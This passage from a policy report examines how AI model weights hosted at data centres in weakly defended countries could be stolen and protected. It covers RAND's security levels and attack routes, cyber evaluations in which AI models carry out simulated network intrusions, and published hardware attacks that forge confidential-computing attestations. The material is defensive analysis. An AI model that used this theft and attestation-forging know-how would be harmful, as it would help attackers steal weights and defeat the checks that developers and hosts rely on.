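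Oxford's reviews came closer to identifying the actual weaknesses, at least in Costa Rica. Statista's *Costa Rica's cybersecurity policy and strategy maturity level as of 2020* gives the country's results in one of the model's five dimensions. Two years before the ransomware attacks, Costa Rica had reached stage 3 for developing a strategy but only stage 1 for protecting critical infrastructure and for crisis management, a difference that an average would have hidden.

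The Albanian review gave good advice, but it was not enough to prevent a breach. The World Bank (2019) reported that the reviewers recommended a national cybersecurity strategy with a dedicated budget. Albania adopted a strategy on 24 December 2020, and about five months later the Iranian hackers got in through a server that staff had not updated. The e-Governance Academy (2022) later gave Albania 7 points out of 7 for policy.

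### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

Four countries that stand out because they were breached cannot show whether high scores generally go with fewer breaches. The next step would be to compare scores with reported incidents across 100 or more countries, but any result would be hard to interpret.

Suppose one country suffers 20 serious intrusions in a year, finds 15 and publishes 10. Another suffers 40, finds 4 and publishes 1. The first looks ten times worse in the published record, although it had half as many intrusions. If its good response team and mandatory disclosure law also give it the higher score, a researcher will find that higher scores go with more published incidents.

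Wealth distorts the comparison too. ITU found that 89% of high-income countries had a national response team, compared with 46% of low-income ones, so a higher score partly reflects a larger budget. Wealthy states also attract more attackers. The academy publishes a measure of digital development beside each score, which a researcher could use to compare countries at similar levels, but this would not solve the problem of undetected breaches.

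Outcomes that outsiders can measure directly are a fairer test, and ITU's report includes one. A security company scanned the internet for DNSSEC, which protects against forged answers when a computer looks up a web address. Adoption was 13.13% in the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics), 11.28% in Europe, 1.52% in Asia and the Pacific, and 0.43% in Africa.

These figures do not match the tiers. Eleven countries in Asia and the Pacific are in the top tier, but none of the former Soviet group is. This is weak evidence against the index, because DNSSEC is only one measure and regional averages can hide large differences between countries. A better test might be to scan government servers in every country for missing security updates and compare the results with the scores, which would not depend on anyone admitting a breach.

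### What the indices were built for

ITU would reject much of this criticism because it never claimed that the GCI measures security. In its answers to common questions, ITU gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement, and says that scores show neither how secure a country is nor how well its measures work. The index is meant to raise awareness and help governments find gaps. Member states told ITU to replace rankings with tiers, and ITU says in its report that small differences between scores can fall within the margin of error.

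The indices are of some use for that purpose. A minister in a country with no response team can see which neighbours have one and copy the law that created it. The academy's entries link to many such laws. Cybil Portal's *Portal of Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM) Review Reports* (2024) reports more than 120 Oxford-style reviews in over 85 countries, and governments can use them to argue for funding.

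Albania has made the largest visible gains. After the 2022 attacks, it passed a new cybersecurity law and adopted a new strategy. Its ITU score rose from 64.32 to 86.51, according to Albanian Times' *Albania rises 23 spots in Global Cybersecurity Ranking*. On the academy's index, it rose from 62.34 to first place in the world, with a score of 98.33 as of August 2026 according to e-Governance Academy's *Albania* (2026).

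That score alone does not show whether Albania made real reforms, improved its paperwork or did both. Government officials supplied the data for six of the seven updates to Albania's entry since late 2023, though the academy's experts reviewed it. A deputy prime minister publicly celebrated an earlier rise to 15th place, according to SCAN TV's *Cybersecurity, we climb to 15th place in the world*. If developers chose host countries for data centres by score, governments would have a strong reason to pursue the easiest points first. That could make the index, which works reasonably well as a checklist for reform, less reliable even for that purpose.

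Low scores are somewhat more informative than high ones, because a country with no response team and no cybercrime law cannot provide much help after a theft. But a low score can also mean that the government ignored ITU's questionnaire or keeps its plans secret, so the developer should check whether the country really lacks these.

### What a weight holder needs to know

A developer that places weights at a foreign site, or a ministry that places its own fine-tuned model there, needs to know how the site's people and machines perform under attack. The most relevant indicators in the indices cover response teams and exercises, but none of the 46 indicators in the table above measures how long it takes to notice an intruder.

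The weight holder can hire a red team, testers who attack the site as a real intruder would, to measure how many hours or days pass before someone notices a theft and how much longer it takes someone to cut the connection. The testers could place a dummy file the size of the model on a server and copy it out twice, once at the Bulgarian spies' average of 71 megabytes a day and once at the Costa Rican gang's much faster rate. Passing a single test is limited evidence, because the testers have a few weeks and an intelligence service can wait for years.

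The academy gave Albania 5 points out of 6 for protecting essential services, mostly because the law identified the operators, required them to manage risks and named a supervisor. Albania got no point for making those operators regularly prove that their security measures worked. Patching times show whether routine work gets done. For each internet-facing server, an operator can list when each security update came out and when staff installed it. The slowest cases matter most, because a good average can hide one forgotten server like the one that let the hackers into Albania. The weight holder can check part of the list by scanning the site from outside.

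No indicator in the table covers staff vetting. The weight holder should ask how many people can enter the machine rooms or log in as administrators, including cleaners, guards and contractors. It should also ask who checked their backgrounds and which records the checkers could search. A check limited to references from former employers would probably miss a criminal record or an undisclosed second income.

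A country may have a national response team that is not free to act. In Albania in 2022, one authority developed cybersecurity policy, supervised operators and served as the national response team. It earned points for all three roles, and the academy's entry names it as the contributor. Combining roles may suit a small country, but it leaves the team partly judging its own work. A developer needs to know who the team reports to, and whether it may warn a foreign company about a breach in a ministry without that ministry's consent. Copies of past warnings, with dates, would be better evidence than the decree that set up the team.

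The ministry that uses the model may be the easiest way in, and the indices have little to offer about any single ministry. Three of the four breached countries had no binding security standard for public-sector digital services. Bulgaria had one from 2019, and spies moved through its state network anyway. Without figures for countries that escaped, nobody can tell whether such a standard reduces risk. More direct evidence is available at the ministry itself:

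- the share of accounts with access to the model that require a second proof of identity;
- the number of accounts that still work after their owners have left;
- the time between a report that a password has been stolen and the moment it stops working, which a tester can measure by making such a report.

All this evidence goes out of date, so the contract has to let the weight holder collect it again. Audit rights should include unannounced visits, access to the logs and repeat tests by a team that the operator did not choose. ITU records whether countries carry out national cybersecurity audits. It found 64 countries that had carried out audits and had a strategy with an action plan, and another 19 that had such a strategy but no audits. A weight holder also needs the auditors' findings and proof that someone fixed the faults.

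Site tests also have gaps. An operator can tidy up before a visit it knows about, and no test of a data centre will show whether local courts convict insiders. The e-Governance Academy's (2022) entries are a useful starting point for questions about the host state. The academy gave Costa Rica 9 points out of 9 for fighting cybercrime because the country had the relevant laws, a police unit, a forensics unit and a round-the-clock contact point for foreign police. A developer's lawyers could then ask the police unit how many intruders it had helped to convict.

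## How strong must defences be to keep model weights from being stolen?

A red team can measure how long a site takes to notice a theft, but the weight holder has to decide what result is good enough, based on who is likely to attack. Defences that defeat a criminal gang may hardly slow an intelligence service, but stronger defences cost more and make a site harder to work in. The usual scale for this decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five classes of attacker and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

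### Five classes of attacker

The table shows what each class can spend on a single operation.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months; or one employee with access | Up to $1 million |
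| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

State attackers have legal protection at home and can intercept communications. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of targets get top priority. Disgruntled employees are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap.

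The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five definitions unchanged and extends the levels to the know-how behind AI models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a new SL5 standard at a workshop about AI data centres.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 routes that an attacker could use to get closer to the weights, in nine groups:

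- running unauthorised code on the victim's machines (4 routes);
- using stolen, guessed or tricked-out credentials (4);
- breaking the access-control system itself (4);
- going round that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights (3);
- attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software or copying a model's behaviour through its answers (5);
- eavesdropping, picking up stray signals from equipment and reaching networks that have no outside connection (3);
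- physical access (7);
- suppliers of equipment, software and services (3);
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people (5).

The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores from RAND:

| Route | Amateur | Professional | Syndicate or insider | State, standard | State, top priority |
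|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks available updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the victim uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
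| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The scores estimate whether a route would take an attacker a useful step closer to stealing the weights from an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A real theft usually needs several such steps, so the scores do not give the chance that a theft would succeed. They are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about spies, suppliers and physical intrusion. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

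The first two rows describe how attackers got into the Albanian and Costa Rican government networks. Both groups were serious attackers, but according to the scores, even an amateur would have about a 50% chance of succeeding with either method.

Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for amateurs, professionals and syndicates but higher for states, although RAND counts eight in its text. Four of the nine are physical, ranging from slipping past access controls to a military takeover. Two more involve placing a trained agent in a job and gaining a hold over the organisation through investments or contracts. Much of states' advantage over criminal gangs therefore lies outside the computer network, where a site depends most on the host country's police and counter-intelligence service.

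### The five security levels

RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding by the route that the defence blocks. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

- SL1 consists of basics that a competent company should already have. Sensitive accounts need a second proof of identity, a log records who opened the weights, and staff install updates within two weeks, or a month if an update is risky.
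- SL2 applies good practice everywhere, without gaps. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops. Staff log in with physical security keys, outside testers attack the system, and someone qualified is on call day and night.
- SL3 assumes that the attacker may already be inside. Even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and at most 20 people can make a full copy. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Anyone walking in from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the machines.
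- SL4 no longer trusts software alone for the most important protections. The hardware itself limits how fast data can leave and keeps the weights encrypted during use. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hackers.
- SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run the model but cannot release it. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone.

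SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

Some of the breached government systems fell short of SL1, the lowest level on this scale. The Surabaya data centre did if Stratsea is right that it did not require a second proof of identity. Albania's document server also did, because an available update had not been installed for about two years.

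No one has tested whether a site at SL3 stops crime syndicates. The levels are based on expert judgement, which is less certain for the higher levels. RAND's experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

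The scale also assumes very large models, of a terabyte or more. SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes of data a month to leave an isolated network after several people have reviewed the data. A ministry's 35-gigabyte model would fit within one month's limit, so smaller models need tighter limits than RAND's.

### What an operator can bring, and what it needs from a state

RAND wrote its measures for AI companies and excluded government action. The table sorts the main measures by who could supply them at a site abroad. The last column is an inference from what each measure requires.

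| Measure | First level | Who can supply it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Updates, encryption, security keys and logs | SL1–SL2 | The operator |
| Reporting serious breaches to the police | SL2 | The host state, with some help from the developer's own country |
| Copy-resistant software, two-person approval and red teams | SL3 | The developer and the operator |
| Checkpoints, frequent patrols and searches for hidden devices | SL3 | The operator, if it can hire reliable guards |
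| Background checks, with repeat screening every six months | SL3 | The host state, which holds the records on local staff |
| Prosecution of insiders | SL3 | The host state |
| Suppliers as secure as the site itself | SL3 | The operator for imported equipment; local firms for power, cooling and telecoms |
| Counter-intelligence help with staff | SL4 | A government |
| Armed guards | SL5 | The operator, with the host state's permission |
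| Lists of highly trusted hardware and software suppliers | SL5 | The security agencies of a capable state |

A good operator can reach SL2 almost anywhere, because nearly everything it requires is software, hardware and working habits that the operator can bring from home. If the operator encrypts traffic before it leaves the building, an untrusted telephone company could see how much data was moving and could cut the line, but it could not read the data.

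SL3 is harder to meet because it covers insiders. Suppose a site needs 20 administrators and 100 guards, electricians and cleaners. The operator could fly in administrators already vetted at home, hire the others locally, and escort them whenever they enter the machine rooms. That would reduce the site's dependence on local police records, though it would cost more and might annoy a government that had hoped for skilled jobs. Deterring insiders is harder because it depends on local courts. RAND recommends warning staff that the organisation will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, but the warning does little to deter them where courts rarely convict.

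SL3 poses another difficulty for a local operator, because RAND allows no third-party service to have access to the weights. A state telephone company running the machines is a third party to the developer. If its administrators can read the weights, the site falls short of SL3, however good its physical security. The developer would have to run the software itself or rely on hardware that prevents the operator from reading the weights.

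SL4 is probably out of reach in a weakly defended country unless another government helps. The attackers at this level are intelligence services, and RAND estimates that bribery and wiretaps would each give them a 60–80% chance of success. An operator can monitor its staff but can't find out which of them a foreign service has approached. RAND also doubts that a standard cloud service can meet SL4, even in a well-defended country. An SL5 site would need protection like that of an embassy's secure rooms and close involvement from the developer's home government.

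All this assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that defence is much harder where a country's own intelligence services use state power against organisations located there.

### What developers have committed to

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that tie stronger protection to more dangerous models. In the versions they issued in 2025, the security commitments were mostly aimed at criminals and ordinary insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3 or below:

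- Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to its strongest models from May 2025. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It left out sophisticated insiders and state operations directed specifically at the company.
- Google DeepMind recommended levels based on RAND's: level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it.
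- OpenAI required stronger security controls for models with "High" capability, and a halt to development at "Critical" until it had defined adequate ones.
- Meta would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it against hacking and theft.
- xAI aimed to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its models.

For a data centre abroad, the most useful of these was a clause in Anthropic's policy that required the company to document how a model would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. A general promise about "our models" does not make clear whether a rented hall in another country gets the same protection as the company's main sites. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a host or customer should ask for the current version and a written statement that names the site.

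Outside assessments have been less reassuring. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She noted that the companies do not state their levels publicly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. IAPS expects those built outside the West to be especially vulnerable. If most developers had not reached SL3 at home, a partner claiming to offer SL4 abroad would need to provide very good evidence.

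### Progress towards SL5

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. Two groups have since worked on SL5, each for a different kind of data centre.

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips with new security features and staff vetting.

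Its main use case is a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. The company would isolate its research network from the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in smaller enclosures, each in a single building, that run only tested and signed code. Every site on the network, wherever it was, would have to meet the same rules, which draw on the American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter unescorted, and they would always have to enter in pairs.

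A major drawback of strong defences is lost convenience. Researchers could not write and run code freely next to the weights, and they would have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several sites. They also do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. Their doubt is about companies working in the United States, and it would be greater for a company hiring in a country with poor records.

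RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about the narrower task of securing data centres that only run finished models, and concludes that they could reach SL5 today with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would check the critical components with mathematical proofs. The site would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, but considers it unsuitable for general use.

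The two groups' timetables are compatible, because running a finished model needs far less flexibility than developing a new one. "Today" refers only to the technology. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so a government could not yet buy one of these sites. A site with fixed software might suit an emergency service that uses the same model for a year, but not a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks.

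Ordinary data-centre standards do not fill the gap. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, finds that they rarely require enough protection against stray signals from equipment, and that normal monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data inside an AI cluster. It suggests adding AI-specific rules to an established standard, as the SL5 draft does. NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in July. Until such work produces an agreed standard, a site's claim to be "SL3" is uncertified.

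### How real defences have fared

The Fireworks breaches described earlier are the closest thing to a field test. The first intruders were only criminals looking for access to resell, but they reached some customers' unfinished weights with stolen credentials. On RAND's scale they were professionals or a syndicate, so full SL3 defences should have stopped them if the levels work as intended.

Heavy spending on security does not guarantee safety either. RAND points to severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

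Some of these failures are basic. In another of RAND's examples, the breach of the password-storage company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. An update fixing the flaw had been available for more than two years. SL2 is meant to prevent this kind of breach by denying access to devices that are behind on security updates.

### How AI makes intrusion cheaper

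RAND's scores are from 2024, and AI has since made some of the lower ones look outdated. The clearest public measurements come from a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a break-in on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten attempts by the end of April 2026. Digital Today adds that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to figure out how an unfamiliar program worked, a task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

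In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the same test on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August, compares it with other models:

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Full attacks completed |
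|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best closed US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 is well behind the best closed models. It failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks that required exploiting known flaws in browser software, whereas the leading models succeeded in 20 on average. But the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. Attackers can therefore run the model on their own machines, where no company can monitor them or close their accounts.

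One success in ten attempts is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10% and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost at most $1,000, which is the entire budget of RAND's amateur. The amateur would no longer need the skills for the later steps, only a way in. RAND already gave amateurs about an even chance of making progress with exposed credentials.

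UK AISI and CAISI explain that the test was easier than a real attack. The evaluators gave the model its initial access to the network and made sure there was a path to the goal. No defenders were watching, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gets it inside.

Because there were no defenders, the result overstates the risk to a well-run company. A failed attempt there would probably raise an alarm, and the attacker might not get another. In Bulgaria's state network before 2026, nobody noticed intruders for five years, so an attacker could have failed nine times and tried again. Monitoring therefore matters more as attempts get cheaper.

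Time limits that seemed strict in 2024 may also be too long. Under RAND's SL2, operators have 21 days to update production systems, and under SL3 they have seven days to install critical security updates. Attackers can learn from an update where the flaw was, and the leading models can already turn some known flaws into working attacks without help. Developers have released stronger models since the summer, so operators should plan to update internet-facing systems within a day or two, or disconnect those systems until they can be updated.

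A dedicated inference site has fewer weak points than a ministry's office network, because it runs little software and needs few accounts. The easier attacks will probably reach the ministry first, so ministry accounts should not be able to download the model's files.

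## Which technical controls hold when the site itself cannot be trusted?

Fast updates and well-managed accounts help only if the people running the site are honest. In a country with weak cyber defences, a local administrator may copy files for money, a technician may open a server for someone else, or a security service may take over the building. The developer then has to rely on controls that it can enforce from its own country, or that the hardware enforces regardless of who controls the site.

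### Encrypted storage with the key in another country

The developer can encrypt the weights file before sending it abroad and keep the key at home, in a hardware security module (a sealed device that stores keys and uses them on request). When a server at the site starts up, it requests the key over the network, decrypts the weights into memory and begins answering users.

Someone who steals a drive, copies the storage system or finds an old backup gets an unreadable file. An operator that receives a local court order for the stored file can comply without revealing the model.

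Encrypted storage protects the weights only until the model starts running. Chips cannot yet do arithmetic on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the server has to hold readable weights in memory, which an administrator can normally read. Encrypted storage also makes the site depend on its connection to the key server. If the connection fails, running machines continue to work, but a machine that crashes cannot restart. A second key server in a third country reduces that risk, but it also has to be defended.

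### Confidential computing, from boot to reply

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it as the fourth most important priority for AI security. The hardware isolates a workload from the machine's administrator and produces an attestation, a signed proof of which software is running. Intel's version for processors is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models.

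*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware does this on a server with an Intel processor. With the developer's key server added, the sequence is as follows:

1. The server starts, and the processor sets aside encrypted memory for a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. The host's operating system never has the memory key.
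2. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone alters a single byte.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode, records its own firmware and settings, and opens an encrypted link to the processor. If there are several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the links between them.
4. Software in the virtual machine collects a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU. Both include a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
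5. The developer's verification service, in another country, checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the fingerprints match an approved list.
6. If they do, the key server releases the key to the weights in a form that only this virtual machine can use.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the encrypted link to the GPU.
8. Users' requests arrive encrypted. The virtual machine decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the replies.

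An intruder or administrator who controls the host's operating system should then be unable to read the weights. If someone alters the serving software, its fingerprint changes and the key never arrives.

The developer still has to trust the chip makers. In step 5, Intel's verification service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA. The security company CENSUS tested the process on Google's cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The main steps worked, but some of the underlying firmware was closed-source, so outsiders could not verify it.

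Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program through an ordinary request ends up inside the protected area. Researchers keep finding weaknesses in the hardware too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, lists about a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines.

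GPU memory is another gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* counts the weights there as protected, but Jain and colleagues point out that only access rules protect them. The weights are unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would slow the chip too much. An attacker who bypassed the access rules by probing the hardware or subverting its firmware could read the weights.

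The protected area is also limited in size. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest available covers a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, and the hardware does not encrypt traffic between racks. If a model is spread across many machines, one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection. They estimate that confidential computing adds roughly 10–20% to delay and conclude that most inference today runs without it. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into regular service, but that there are no common standards for attestation.

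### Cheap attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, two research teams published three attacks that defeat these protections using cheap equipment and physical access to a server's memory modules. A fourth attack, published in 2026, required no added hardware.

| Attack | Chips | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel servers with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Took a signing key in under 45 minutes and forged attestations |
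| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel; broke AMD's protection |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Took Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines; took signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (May 2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | None, software only | Took the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

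The WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities developed Battering RAM. Their earlier attack, BadRAM, used equipment costing $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD issued a fix for BadRAM, but Battering RAM bypasses it.

*TEE.fail* matters most for AI. In this attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a stolen Intel key to sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run GPU workloads, including a program for using a language model, without any protection while passing every check. They did not steal a model's weights, but a developer's key server that relied on those checks would have released the key in step 6 to a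 machine whose owner could read everything.

An earlier estimate put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, and they think hobbyists could do the same.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's server processor from 2021. Anyone with that secret can presumably make an outdated or altered machine appear fully updated. Physical security would not stop this kind of attack, so a developer should not release keys to that generation of chips.

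AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix, because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the affected processors as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. In a statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says that an optional setting on its newer chips gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises customers to check the physical security of the machines they rely on.

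A quick fix is unlikely because server chips encrypt the same data in the same memory location the same way every time, which lets an observer look for patterns. Intel gave up a stronger method when it increased protected memory from 512 megabytes to as much as a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no update can change this on existing processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

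### Why physical access matters most at weakly guarded sites

Confidential computing is still useful, because a remote criminal cannot attach equipment to a memory module and most break-ins described so far came over a network. But the physical attacks make its protection depend on who can reach the machine. People once believed that the equipment for these attacks cost $170,000 and needed a laboratory, and that cost was itself a barrier. The equipment now costs under $1,000, so the main remaining obstacles are guards, locked doors and the honesty of technicians.

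A country with weak cyber defences is least able to guarantee these, because its background checks and courts are unreliable. KU Leuven says Battering RAM could realistically be carried out by maintenance staff or through state surveillance, and that it leaves no trace.

Research on protecting models tends to exclude physical attacks, as chip makers do. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for using attestation to prove facts about large models, assumes that the attacker controls the host computer, but it does not cover attacks on the memory connections or swapped GPUs. Those exclusions suit a well-guarded data centre in Virginia, but at a site abroad with unvetted staff, the excluded attacks may be the most likely.

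The attacker may not need to enter the developer's site. They could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate a protected machine. The developer can prevent this by keeping a list of the individual processors it has delivered and refusing keys to all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists. The attacker then has to take a key from a listed machine, which again requires getting into the building.

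### Tamper detection

A developer can make it harder to open a server unnoticed by using numbered seals, cameras and switches that detect when a case is opened, provided their alerts go to someone outside the country. A camera whose recordings stay with the local guards is of little use if the guards are involved in the tampering.

Restarts are a useful warning sign of tampering, because a technician normally has to switch a server off to fit anything between its processor and its memory. The server needs the key again when it comes back on, so the developer can withhold the key after any unexplained restart until someone it trusts has inspected the machine. This is inexpensive, but it will cause delays in a country with frequent power cuts, where most restarts do not involve tampering.

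Stronger designs destroy the secret if anyone tries to reach it. Hardware security modules already work this way, but they hold only keys and do little computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Operators might object because a false alarm could destroy an expensive accelerator.

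Tamper detection relies on the machine being sound on arrival. An attacker who alters a cable, a power unit or a circuit board before delivery leaves the seals intact. An attacker can also infer a chip's encryption keys without opening the machine, by measuring the chip's power use or radio emissions. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this.

### Location checks

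A valid attestation does not show where a machine is. Flashbots, a research company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, notes that the attestation looks identical whether the server is in a large cloud company's data centre or in a garage. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to tie a confidential-computing machine to a known data centre.

Another method estimates a chip's location from its response time. Servers at known places send the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. At the speed of light in glass fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot send it faster than light. Using several servers in different directions narrows down the area where the chip could be.

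This can reveal that someone has shipped a chip to another continent, but not that someone has moved it across town, because 20 kilometres changes the round trip by only a fifth of a millisecond, less than ordinary variation in network delay. A more serious weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location. A cheap computer left at the approved address could sign the replies while the accelerator ran elsewhere. The attacks of 2025 show that extracting keys from server processors is affordable, although nobody has demonstrated it on a chip designed for location checks.

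Inspectors can check the location of chips without new technology by visiting, counting them and installing cameras. But even a perfect location check has limited value in a weakly defended country. It was designed to reassure users that a machine is in a proper data centre and not in the hands of a stranger. If the guards there take bribes, an attacker can get access to the machine without moving it.

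### Two-person approval and remote-only administration

A developer can refuse to give local staff any accounts on the machines. Technicians replace failed parts, while administrators in the developer's own country do everything else over an encrypted connection. The servers reject any sensitive command unless two administrators have signed it.

Requiring two administrators to approve access would have made the Costa Rican break-in harder, because one stolen password would not have been enough. A criminal would also have to bribe two administrators, in a country where the police can investigate them.

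The most important approvals concern the key server. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to its list of approved software can approve their own program for copying the weights and receive the key. The protections at the foreign site would not stop the theft, because they would treat the program as legitimate. The list, the rules for releasing keys and the records of who changed them therefore need stricter controls than ordinary administrative settings.

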